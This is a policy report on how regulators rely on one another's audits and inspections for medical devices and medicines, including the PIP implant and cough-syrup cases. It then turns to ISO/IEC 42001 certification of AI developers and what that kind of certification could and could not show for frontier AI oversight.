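The five regulators have promised to use the reports, but in different ways. *Current Application of the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* (Ishibashi, Kondoh and Kusakabe, 2024) found large differences in how much they use the program in practice. *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026) gives a newer figure for Brazil.

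| Country | Use of an MDSAP report or certificate | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Compulsory for selling all but the lowest-risk devices | 100% since 2019 |
| Brazil | Can replace the inspection needed to sell higher-risk devices | 55% of factory certificates in 2020, 65% by April 2026 |
| United States | Can replace a routine FDA inspection | 46% of inspections in 2019 |
| Japan | Can replace a site visit with a review of documents | 33% of applications to the regulator in fiscal 2022 |
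| Australia | Counts as part of the evidence that a maker meets the rules | No published figure |

Japan uses MDSAP almost entirely for factories abroad, where sending an inspector is expensive. In fiscal 2022, 308 of the 324 sites in applications that used MDSAP were outside Japan. Brazil is considering whether to make MDSAP compulsory for foreign manufacturers.

The FDA does more of the work itself. It still inspects factories before approving the highest-risk devices, because the five countries assess devices differently and don't agree on whether a regulator or a private body should make the final decision. It also investigates specific suspicions itself. The FDA will issue a warning based on an MDSAP report, but it has to inspect the factory itself before going to court, because MDSAP auditors describe evidence in their reports but don't have to collect it. It can also use a good report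 to close some warnings or to let a company's products back into the country, and it can ask an auditor to look into a whistleblower's complaint.

Even if regulators made full use of the audit reports, the devices themselves would still need to be assessed. *The Shape of Medical Devices Regulation in the United Kingdom* makes this point about British plans to join the programme, noting that the quality system is only one part of what an assessor examines before a device can go on sale. A shared audit of an AI developer's procedures would have the same limit.

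Ishibashi and colleagues note that one regulator can generally rely on another's inspection only if the product is exactly the same version. Medical devices change often, so regulators have begun approving some changes to AI devices in advance. The same-version requirement could also make it hard to share audits of frontier models, since a model may change several times before a foreign regulator finishes reading its audit.

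### Does it save money?

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) probably helps companies that sell in several of its five member countries, but the evidence is thin. Ishibashi and colleagues describe it as cheaper than a regulator's own site visits and about as reliable, but they didn't measure cost or reliability. Their figures show only how often regulators use the programme. The lead author also works for the Japanese regulator, which helps run it.

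In 2024, 85 per cent of companies surveyed in Japan said that MDSAP had let them reduce site audits, and 67.5 per cent saw a cost benefit, according to Ishibashi's 2026 slides. The sample may have been as small as 40, which would fit both percentages. Companies that choose to join and stay in a programme are also likely to think well of it.

The FDA's saving is easier to see. In 2019 it used 991 MDSAP reports in place of its own inspections and carried out 1,153 routine inspections itself. None of these figures show whether recalls or injuries were more common at the factories it didn't visit, which would be more useful to know.

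MDSAP has worked less well for small companies that sell in Canada. Canada closed its national audit scheme at the start of 2019 and has since accepted only MDSAP audits. *Barrier to Entry*, a critique by doctors concerned about access to a nerve-stimulating implant, cites reports of audit fees two to three times higher than before and certification costs of $35,000 to $80,000 a year. A company that sells only in Canada gets little for the extra money, because it had no duplicate audits to avoid. If a country with a small market required an international certificate from AI developers, they could face the same problem, and some might decide not to sell there.

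### How Europe supervises its notified bodies

A European manufacturer can apply to any notified body in the EU that covers its type of device. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and, for riskier devices, also examines the technical and clinical evidence. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. National regulators monitor devices on the market and can order dangerous ones withdrawn.

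One lax notified body can therefore let a bad device into every member state. Before 2013, each state designated its own notified bodies with little outside scrutiny. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, other states take part:

1. The home authority reviews the applicant's documents.
2. A joint team, normally one expert from the European Commission and two from other member states, visits the applicant together with the home authority.
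3. The applicant corrects any faults, and the joint team gives its opinion.
4. A committee of all member states makes a recommendation, which the home authority has to consider before it decides.
5. Other states and the Commission then have 28 days to object.

The home authority must reassess each notified body every year. Joint teams return for a full reassessment every five years. Before a 2023 rule change, they returned after three years and then every four.

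This is a form of peer evaluation, similar to how MDSAP's regulators assess their auditors. However, an MDSAP regulator can ignore a report it distrusts, while an EU state has to let a certified device onto its market unless it can show that something is wrong.

### The PIP breast implants

Perhaps 300,000 to 400,000 women around the world received silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company since 1997. PIP's files described an approved medical gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone.

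TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It checked the quality system and the design file but never examined PIP's purchasing records or tested an implant. The records would probably have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before the auditors came.

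The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000 because the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and sent a warning letter listing at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. PIP kept selling implants in Europe for another decade. French inspectors found the industrial gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A British review later concluded that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands.

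A court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. It was harder to decide what the auditor, TÜV Rheinland, owed patients. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, but in another case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

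EU officials acted faster than the courts. In 2013, the Commission introduced the joint assessments of notified bodies and recommended surprise audits at least every three years. The 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to carry out surprise audits at least once every five years and to test samples from production or the market.

An MDSAP auditor might well have missed the fraud too, because the programme's routine audits are also announced in advance. An AI developer could similarly let auditors test one version of a model and give customers another. To catch this, auditors would need to test the model that customers use, without warning the developer first.

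### Too few notified bodies

The 2017 regulation required every notified body to qualify again under stricter rules. Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices before the PIP scandal, but only around 20 had qualified when the new rules took effect on 26 May 2021. These bodies had to examine new devices and recertify most of those already on the market.

By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Approval often took 13 to 18 months. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the old law were still valid, and about 17,000 of them would have expired in the first five months of 2024. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody thought were unsafe. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers that applied in time until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The number of notified bodies rose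 to around 50 by 2025.

The shortage also affected MDSAP, because some of the same companies do both kinds of work. In *Industry perspective*, a German manufacturer expected to wait years for an MDSAP audit and thought Canada was mistaken to close its national scheme.

The Commission proposed a broader reform on 16 December 2025. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would end the fixed five-year recertification cycle, relax the classification of some devices and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), but it is not yet law.

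An association of German testing companies objects in an open letter, announced in TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, that the reform would endanger patients by largely abolishing surprise audits. Its members earn money from audits, so it has an interest in keeping them, but surprise audits were Europe's main response to a fraud that auditors had missed for years on announced visits. According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, notified bodies have also asked for access to the EU's device database, without which they would struggle to focus on the riskiest manufacturers.

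Europe had good reasons to demand better auditors, but it set the deadline before it knew how many could qualify. A law requiring AI developers to get certificates could face a shortage of auditors sooner, because far fewer companies can test a frontier model than can inspect a factory. Governments would then have to choose between delaying the requirement and accepting weaker auditors.

### How Switzerland lost its recognition

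From 2002, Switzerland and the EU accepted each other's certificates for medical devices under a mutual recognition agreement. They needed to update the agreement before a new EU regulation on devices took effect on 26 May 2021. The EU refused to update it without progress on a wider treaty about how Switzerland would follow EU law in the parts of the single market it participates in. The Swiss government ended the treaty talks on the day the regulation took effect, and recognition for devices lapsed.

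Swiss manufacturers had to appoint a representative inside the EU, arrange for an importer and change their labels, even though nobody claimed that their devices had become less safe. Switzerland's only notified body for devices lost its EU status, and the Swiss regulator lost access to the EU's system for sharing safety information. The industry association Swiss Medtech, which wanted the agreement back, estimated the cost to exporters at 114 million Swiss francs at first and 75 million a year after that, or roughly 2 and 1.4 per cent of the value of their exports to the EU.

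Switzerland kept accepting devices with EU certificates because its hospitals depended on those devices. But it required foreign manufacturers to appoint a Swiss representative, which gave small suppliers a reason to leave the Swiss market. As the larger side, the EU could therefore withdraw recognition with fairly little harm to itself, while Switzerland had little choice but to keep relying on EU certificates.

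The damage to exports seems to have been bearable. *Swiss medtech firms sounds alarm about domestic industry* (Pfaff, 2026) reported that the industry was doing well abroad but struggling at home, and the lapse is only one possible reason for that.

After politics ended recognition, Switzerland and the EU negotiated a new package of agreements that would update the recognition agreement (Rigendinger, 2025, *The Swiss-EU bilateral treaty updates, explained*). The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November 2026 with 584 votes in favour (Le News, 2026, *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland*). Switzerland still has to approve it, which will probably involve a popular vote. Swiss device makers have now been without recognition for more than five years.

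## How do medicines regulators rely on one another's inspections?

Before a foreign drug goes on sale, a medicines regulator normally decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, based mostly on clinical trials, and whether the factory follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making and controlling medicines. Regulators accept one another's work on factories far more readily than on benefits and risks. The United States and the European Union, for example, rely on each other's factory inspections, but a company still needs separate approval for its drug in each.

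### Approving a drug and inspecting a factory

Factory inspections are easier to share because many countries have much the same rules. The EU's GMP guide is practically identical to that of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a worldwide association of inspectorates. Contamination at a factory also matters equally to patients in every country it supplies.

Approving a drug takes more judgement than an inspection does, because regulators differ on how much benefit is enough and how much uncertainty patients should bear. They can therefore reach different decisions without doubting each other's competence. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Six months later, the expert committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended refusing it, based on largely the same trials.

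Regulators share some of the work of reviewing drugs. The Access Consortium is made up of the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK, whose regulator, MHRA, chairs it in 2026. Members can divide up a new drug's file and comment on each other's sections, but each makes its own decision. The EU goes further for many new drugs. EMA carries out a single review, and the European Commission grants a single licence that is valid in every member state. This is possible because those states share a body of law and a court.

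AI oversight could be split in the same way. One country could accept another's finding on whether a frontier developer ran the tests it promised to run, since that is a question of fact. Governments will probably want to decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a judgment closer to a drug approval.

### How an inspectorate joins PIC/S

PIC/S grew out of a 1970 treaty, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, whose members recognised each other's inspections. According to PIC/S, it emerged in the early 1990s that European law prevented new countries from joining the treaty. The inspectorates therefore set up a looser scheme alongside it in 1995. The scheme is an association under Swiss law, and regulators belong to it directly, without their governments signing a treaty.

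PIC/S's *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025) set out how a regulator joins:

1. It fills in a questionnaire, assesses itself against a checklist and pays a charge, which was 24,000 Swiss francs in 2025.
2. PIC/S appoints a rapporteur, an official from a member authority, who leads a team that reviews the documents.
3. The team visits the applicant, goes through 78 indicators with it and watches its inspectors at work in at least two factories.
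4. The applicant corrects any faults, and the team may come back to check.
5. Every existing member has to consent.

The process should take no more than six years, and an applicant that takes longer may have to start again. PIC/S can skip the visit if two other members have assessed the applicant in the past five years.

Before applying to join PIC/S, regulators can go through a "pre-accession" stage of up to two years to find out where they fall short. China's regulator applied for this stage in September 2021 (PIC/S, 2021). Jordan's regulator completed the stage and submitted its full application in January 2021. Assessors did not visit until April 2025, and Jordan became the 57th member on 1 January 2026. Large regulators don't seem to join much faster. The FDA applied in 2005, and a team of five assessed it over two visits, as PharmTech's *FDA Obtains Sought-After PIC/S Membership* recounts.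 It joined in 2011.

PIC/S's founding members went many years without being assessed themselves. Its *Compliance* page describes a programme, launched in 2000, that fixed this by regularly reassessing every member. The same problem could arise in AI, because the first countries to set up a recognition scheme would probably have the most advanced developers and might consider themselves above inspection.

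PIC/S members don't have to accept one another's inspections. The association's founding text, *Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2019), says there is "no obligation to accept the conclusions" of another member. Members also don't have to share a report when another member asks for one. The association adopted a revised text in November 2026 and describes the arrangement as still legally non-binding.

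PIC/S members get a common rulebook, training, and a confidential way to ask whether anyone has already inspected a factory. They must also warn each other immediately about any medicine that poses an imminent and serious danger. Guidance adopted by PIC/S (2018) explains how a regulator can approve a foreign factory without visiting it, by relying on another authority's inspection. *Broader Acceptance of GMP Inspection Reports from PIC/S Countries* reports that the heads of the Access Consortium agencies want to rely more on each other's inspections.

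PIC/S members do not have to accept one another's inspection reports, which has probably helped the scheme grow. If they did, they would have a strong reason to vote against any applicant they had doubts about, and a single vote is enough to block admission. IFPMA's *Advancing GMP inspection reliance from pilots to practice* (2026), a position paper from the drug industry's international federation, says that reliance is "becoming the norm" within PIC/S but that only mutual recognition agreements make it a legal obligation.

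### The agreement between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States first agreed to rely on each other's good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections in 1998, but never fully carried out the agreement, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Each EU member state inspects the factories on its own territory, so the FDA had to decide whether it trusted each country's inspectors. In 2012 Congress authorised the FDA to recognise inspections by foreign regulators it found capable of meeting US requirements.

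The two sides then rewrote the part of the agreement on medicines. Their new annex, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), required the EU to assess the FDA once and the FDA to assess all 28 member states, which then included Britain. Under seven criteria that applied to both sides, an authority needed, among other things, the legal power to inspect, enough resources, trained inspectors, a sound way of handling conflicts of interest, and the means to act against bad medicines. Its procedures did not have to match its assessor's.

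Each European authority sent the FDA a package that included:

- a report by other European inspectors who had audited it, on an audit that the FDA could attend as an observer;
- four of its own inspection reports;
- the training files of the inspectors who carried out those inspections;
- a questionnaire on conflicts of interest, signed by a senior official;
- a list of the factories it oversees.

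The FDA had two assessment teams and allowed 70 days to assess each authority, starting when it had the documents in English. It relied partly on the audits that European inspectorates already did of one another. PIC/S also accepts the results of these audits, so one good audit could serve several purposes.

The annex also set two deadlines for the FDA's assessments. Recognition would begin on 1 November 2017 only if the FDA had assessed eight authorities by then. The annex would lapse if the FDA had not assessed all the authorities by 15 July 2019, with extra time only for those that sent their documents late. The FDA recognised the first group on 1 November 2017, Germany on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline. The risk of losing the whole agreement probably helped the FDA finish on time. The parties still needed 21 years to get from the first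 agreement to full coverage, even though both had experienced inspectors and similar rules throughout.

#### What each side has to accept

Under the annex, accepting an inspection report means relying on its factual findings. If Italian inspectors report a torn air filter above a filling line, the FDA accepts that the filter is torn and decides for itself what to do about it. An authority has 30 days to send a report the other side requests.

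The importing side can refuse an inspection report that looks inconsistent or doesn't fit with defects found in the product, as long as it gives reasons. It can ask the local authority to inspect again, and do the inspection itself if that authority declines. It can also inspect any factory on the other side after giving written notice, although under the annex this should be the exception. If an inspectorate deteriorates, the other side can suspend its recognition of that authority and keep recognising the others. Recognised European authorities must also be audited every five to six years, and the FDA can observe these audits.

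Since 11 July 2019, European importers have no longer had to retest each batch of human medicines from the United States if the maker has tested it there and supplies a certificate. This may be worth as much to a drug company as having fewer inspections.

The agreement has grown slowly since then. The two sides extended it to veterinary medicines in May 2023, initially for 16 member states, and the FDA finished assessing the others on 29 May 2026. Each side may also use the other's inspections of factories in third countries such as India. The FDA began doing this in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped most travel, and the EU has allowed its national authorities to do so case by case since October 2025.

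The agreement excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, veterinary vaccines and similar products, gene and cell therapies, and drugs for clinical trials. It also doesn't yet cover human vaccines or medicines made from plasma. Under the annex, the two sides were to consider including them by July 2022, but EMA still listed that decision as pending in June 2026. Recognition has thus come last, or not at all, for the products that are biologically hardest to control. Recognition of inspections would probably come late, if at all, for frontier models too.

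### How many inspections does it save?

FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* shows that in fiscal 2025 the agency recognised 392 routine inspections by European regulators, 368 listed under the EU and 24 under Britain. That year it also completed 3,732 inspections of its own at drug and device factories worldwide, including 227 in the EU. Those 227 don't necessarily repeat European work, because some may have been of device factories, which the agreement doesn't cover.

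Another FDA report, the *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, counts far fewer partner inspections, only 61 in fiscal 2025, alongside 1,248 by FDA itself. The previous year's count was a record 198, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA* summary. The two FDA reports cover different products, which may explain some of the sixfold gap, but not obviously all of it. Anyone claiming a precise saving should say which count they are using.

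The number of FDA inspections in each country is better evidence. These figures come from *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, and leave out inspections by foreign partners.

| Location | FDA drug inspections, fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 20 | −71% |
| Switzerland | 29 | 37 | +28% |
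| India | 305 | 212 | −30% |
| China | 167 | 90 | −46% |
| United States | 694 | 444 | −36% |
| All countries | 1,671 | 1,065 | −36% |

FDA inspections fell in every country shown except Switzerland, mainly because the agency had lost investigators and was recovering from the pandemic. But they fell about twice as much in Germany, whose inspections the FDA had recognised since June 2019, as they did overall, and they rose in Switzerland, which had no such agreement until 2023. The numbers are small and Germany is only one country, but the pattern is consistent with recognition replacing visits.

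The agreement was also supposed to free inspectors to visit riskier places, but there was little sign of this by 2023. India and China together received 48 per cent of the FDA's foreign inspections in 2019 and 49 per cent in 2023. A staff shortage may be the reason, as GAO found that seven of the nine investigator posts in the FDA's China office were vacant in June 2024. The two countries' share was about 61 per cent in the quality report for fiscal 2025, but that report leaves out pre-approval inspections and includes those by partners, so the rise may not be real.

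The FDA also uses partner inspections to judge factories named in pending drug applications. It used 69 in fiscal 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still decided for itself whether to approve each drug. Companies also need permission for many later changes to an approved drug or its production, and the change plans for AI devices are similar to these rules.

### How small agencies use others' work

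Many countries have only a few inspectors, or none who can travel, so they rely on other regulators' work without being recognised themselves. The World Health Organization (WHO) helps them in three main ways.

Prequalification is the oldest of these arrangements. WHO reviews a product's data, inspects the factory and, if satisfied, puts the product on a public list. The program began with vaccines in the 1980s and added medicines in 2001, first for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. UN agencies and large donors buy from the list, so manufacturers have a strong reason to apply even though WHO cannot license anything. With the manufacturer's consent, a national regulator can also ask for WHO's confidential assessment reports, and it aims to reach its own decision within 90 days of receiving them.

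WHO also grades regulators, using a tool with more than 250 indicators and four maturity levels. At level 1, only some parts of a regulatory system exist. Level 3 means the system is stable and works well, and level 4 means it is advanced and keeps improving. Ghana reached level 3 in 2020 but started pre-accession to PIC/S only in November 2025, which suggests that a level 3 regulator may still be years away from foreign inspectorates treating it as a peer.

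The third is WHO Listed Authorities, a list of regulators that others can safely rely on. Buyers and small regulators previously looked for approval by a "stringent" authority, a label that depended largely on membership in a group of mostly rich-country regulators. To be listed, an authority needs at least maturity level 3 and must pass a further evaluation of its performance in practice. WHO can list an authority for particular functions, such as inspections but not drug approvals. The list had 33 authorities when it expanded to include many European regulators, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *European authorities recognised for leading medicine regulatory oversight*.

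A small country can use such a list without negotiating with anyone on it. If a listed authority has approved a drug, the country could give it a shorter review, like the one Singapore gives to devices. But a product made only for export may never have gone through the listed authority's full review.

### The toxic cough syrups of 2022

In late July 2022 a doctor in The Gambia reported that unusual numbers of young children were arriving at hospital with failing kidneys. About 70 died. Tests found diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, two poisonous industrial solvents, in four syrups from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in Haryana, India. These solvents can end up in medicines when someone substitutes them for safe but more expensive ingredients such as propylene glycol.

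The state regulator in Haryana had licensed Maiden to make the four syrups. The company made them only for export and had sent them only to The Gambia. India's health ministry said that importing countries usually test such products before releasing them, but The Gambia had no laboratory that could do so. Prequalification, WHO's system for identifying trusted products, offered no protection either, because it doesn't cover ordinary cough syrups.

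Indian inspectors went back to the factory in October 2022 and found 12 violations. One was that Maiden had not tested its propylene glycol for the two poisons. Haryana then stopped production. India later said that samples kept at the factory had passed government tests, and it disputed the link to the deaths. But Gambian and American investigators concluded in 2023 that contaminated imported medicines had very probably caused the outbreak.

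Diethylene glycol had killed about 100 Americans in 1937 and had caused mass poisonings in several countries since. Inspectors knew what test to ask for, but nobody made sure the manufacturer ran it. After the deaths in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan, the FDA repeated that companies should test every container of high-risk ingredients instead of relying only on the supplier's certificate.

Indonesia is a harder case for supporters of peer evaluation. More than 200 children died there in 2022 from syrups made by Indonesian companies, whose suppliers had passed off industrial solvents as pharmaceutical ingredients. Indonesia's regulator had been a member of PIC/S since 2012, which meant that foreign inspectors had found its inspection system sound. But those inspectors had not examined every ingredient supplier, and apparently the regulator had not either.

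The warning took more than two months to reach other countries. WHO issued a global alert naming the four Gambian syrups on 5 October 2022. India and The Gambia were outside PIC/S, so neither had a duty to use its alert system. The WHO alert did help Indonesia, where officials had been trying to explain cases of kidney failure. After reading it, they began testing for the same solvents, and later that month they told pharmacies to stop selling syrups.

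The Gambia responded by no longer relying solely on the exporting country's regulator. From July 2023, it required an independent laboratory company in India to inspect and test medicines before they were shipped. A country that imports AI models and can't test them could similarly choose its own auditor in the developer's country, provided that the developer gave the auditor access.

In June 2023, India also began requiring government laboratories to test cough syrups before export. The rule did not apply to syrups for sale in India. In the autumn of 2025, a contaminated syrup from a factory in Tamil Nadu killed more than 20 children in India, most of them in the state of Madhya Pradesh.

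## How does the ISO accreditation system work, and what does it certify in AI?

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certifiers do that, and national accreditors vouch for the certifiers. Certificates issued under this system have been accepted across borders for decades, mostly without treaties. The system now also covers companies that make or use AI, through the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001. This standard addresses how a company manages AI and does not set a test that a model has to pass. Several of the largest AI companies are certified to it.

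### How accreditors check certifiers and each other

Some accreditors are part of the state and others are private. Singapore's belongs to the government, and India's NABCB is part of a council that government and industry set up together. ANAB, a large American accreditor, belongs to a private non-profit. All of them are supposed to follow ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. They judge each applicant against a second standard, which depends on the work the applicant does.

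| Who applies for accreditation | Standard | What it could do in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus 42006 for AI | Audit how a developer manages risk |
| Laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Run a defined test on a model |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examine a data centre's security |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certify a particular AI product |

Almost all the activity in AI so far is in the first row.

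An accreditor first reviews the certifier's documents. On NABCB's form for this stage, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the certifier goes through the two standards clause by clause and cites the document that addresses each requirement. NABCB's assessors then mark each requirement yes or no. Next, accreditors visit the certifier's offices and watch its auditors audit a client. Under ISO/IEC 17011, accreditors must start a new assessment at least every five years and visit at least every two years, and they can't sell certification themselves.

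In peer evaluation, accreditors assess each other much as they assess certifiers. A team from other countries' accreditors reads the files of the accreditor under review, visits it and watches it assess a certifier, usually about every four years. Regional groups, such as APAC in Asia and the Pacific, organise much of this work. An accreditor that passes can sign the multilateral arrangement, in which each member agrees to treat certificates issued under the others' accreditation as equivalent to those issued under its own.

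Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), the world body that runs this arrangement, combines the work of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which covered certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which covered laboratories and inspectors. Global ACI launched its own recognition arrangement as soon as it began full operations, according to ILAC's press release. Nobody had to reapply, and Singapore's accreditor, SAC, says existing accreditations stay valid and certifiers can keep using the old marks during the transition. The merger could be convenient for AI, because one arrangement can now cover both the certifier that reviews a developer's procedures and the laboratory that tests its models. But somebody would first have to write a test method that laboratories could be accredited for.

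The system has two weaknesses. First, certifiers pay the accreditors that check them, just as companies pay the certifiers that check them. Second, accreditation is usually voluntary, so anyone can set up as a certifier and issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without accreditation. It is therefore worth checking whether a certificate carries an accreditor's mark.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a company

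ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. To meet the standard, an organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign clear responsibilities, assess the risks, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. It then chooses controls to deal with the risks, monitors whether they work, and corrects what goes wrong.

An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and how staff can report concerns. A company can leave out a control if it gives a reason. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", which the auditor works from. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, which advertises Google's own certificate, says that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls.

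So the company largely decides how strict its own rules are. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier, decides to hold back a model only if the model can break into a well-defended bank without human help. An auditor can check that Larkspur assessed the risk, ran the test its procedure calls for, and had a senior person review the result. The auditor could object if the assessment was plainly inadequate. But the standard sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities, so the auditor has no basis for objecting if Larkspur's threshold is merely too high.

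### How the audit goes

The British certifier LRQA explains its procedure to clients in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*. Other accredited certifiers follow the same basic sequence because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it.

1. Stage 1 is a visit of about two days to review documents. The auditor looks at the policy, the risk assessment, the choice of controls and the records of internal audits, and plans the main audit.
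2. Stage 2 checks whether the company does what its documents describe. Auditors interview managers and staff, look at records, and test a sample of the controls. By then the company must have carried out at least one internal audit and one management review of its own.
3. The auditor sorts faults into major and minor. A major fault is a missing or failed part of the system, or anything that raises serious doubt about whether the company can meet its own objectives or the law, and it delays the certificate until a follow-up visit. For a minor fault, a plan to correct it is enough.
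4. Someone at LRQA who is independent of the audit reviews the file before the certificate goes out.
5. Surveillance visits follow, normally every six months at LRQA. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires only one each calendar year.
6. The certificate lasts three years, after which the company needs a fuller audit to renew it.

LRQA warns that auditors work from samples and may miss problems. It also shares its reports only with the accreditor unless the client agrees to release them. A foreign regulator would therefore normally see only the certificate, whereas regulators in the medical device programme, MDSAP, receive the full audit report with every fault graded.

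The audits are short. Sensiba, another certifier, publishes a table of auditor days that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. A company that produces AI and has up to 10 people working on it needs five auditor days. A company with 126 to 175 people working on AI needs 13, or 17.5 if it also provides or uses AI. Even 17.5 days comes to only about an hour of auditing, including the write-up, for each person who works on AI. That may be plenty for checking procedures, but it would not leave time to test a frontier model as well.

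### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

Certifiers began auditing AI management systems before there was a standard specifically for certifiers doing this work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for them to the general ones for certifiers of management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). By then, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft had all received their first certificates for AI management systems.

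NABCB's form reproduces many of the new clauses. An auditor needs a university-level education, four years in a full-time IT or data-protection job, and at least a year of work involving AI. The auditor must also have had 24 hours of training and have taken part, under supervision, in at least three management-system audits or ten days of auditing in the past five years. A team leader must have experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after 2025, three information-security audits can substitute for these, presumably because too few people had the required experience when the standard came out.

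These requirements are sensible for auditors who will read risk registers. But one year of AI-related work is very little preparation for judging how well a developer has tested whether its models can help with biological weapons, and the standard does not require that skill. It requires the team as a whole to understand the client's technical field, and lists natural language processing and computer vision as examples. Proposals to accredit auditors specifically for frontier AI are meant to address this gap.

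The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A certifier can't advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it can't do their internal audits under another name. It may point out opportunities for improvement but can't recommend particular solutions. It can't subcontract the audit to another firm. It also needs insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to the client's revenue, which could become expensive for certifiers of the biggest AI companies.

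A client can ask to withhold confidential material, including source code and raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can still do an adequate audit, and refuse to go ahead if it can't. This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the decision to the certifier, which loses the client if it refuses.

### Which AI developers have a certificate

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in November 2024 that it had a certificate for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several developers. Anthropic (2025) followed in January 2025 with a certificate from Schellman, a certifier that ANAB accredits. Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and Microsoft has since added its Azure AI Foundry Models service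 and Security Copilot. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists information security and privacy certificates for its enterprise products, but public sources disagree about whether the company also has one for AI management.

Most of these companies describe the certificate by naming products, which can suggest that the auditor approved the products. Anthropic's announcement called it independent validation of a framework for managing risk, including "rigorous testing and monitoring". Outsiders can't easily tell which parts of the company the auditors examined. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope, so a reader has to get the certificate from Anthropic's Trust Center. Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, but this doesn't show whether the scope includes, for example, the training of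 unreleased models.

Microsoft was able to change Copilot's default model and keep its certificate because the auditor was certifying the process for reviewing such changes. Between the first and second audits, GPT-5 became the default model, Anthropic's Claude models became an option, and Microsoft brought a third system, Copilot Studio, under the same management system. The auditor recorded no faults and no suggestions for improvement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. That article calls the second audit a recertification, but Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it a surveillance audit, which fits the three-year cycle better.

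AWS also reported no findings from its first surveillance audit. Both companies may run excellent systems. Companies are also more likely to publicise a clean audit than a bad one, and a standard is easier to pass without findings when each company can choose its own controls.

### One certificate in detail

Automation Anywhere is a Californian company that sells software for automating office work. Its certificate is public and typical in form, though the company isn't a frontier developer. The certificate, A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028.

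The scope covers all the AI-based automation products, including AI agents, that the company delivers to customers from its own cloud accounts. It includes both the company's own models and outside large language models accessed through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It lists the departments involved, from engineering to human resources, and one site, the headquarters in San Jose. It refers to version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated June 2025, but does not reproduce it, so customers have to ask which controls the company left out.

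A-LIGN states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, and forbids the company to put the certification mark on them. This is standard practice, and ISO/IEC 42006 now requires every such certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling.

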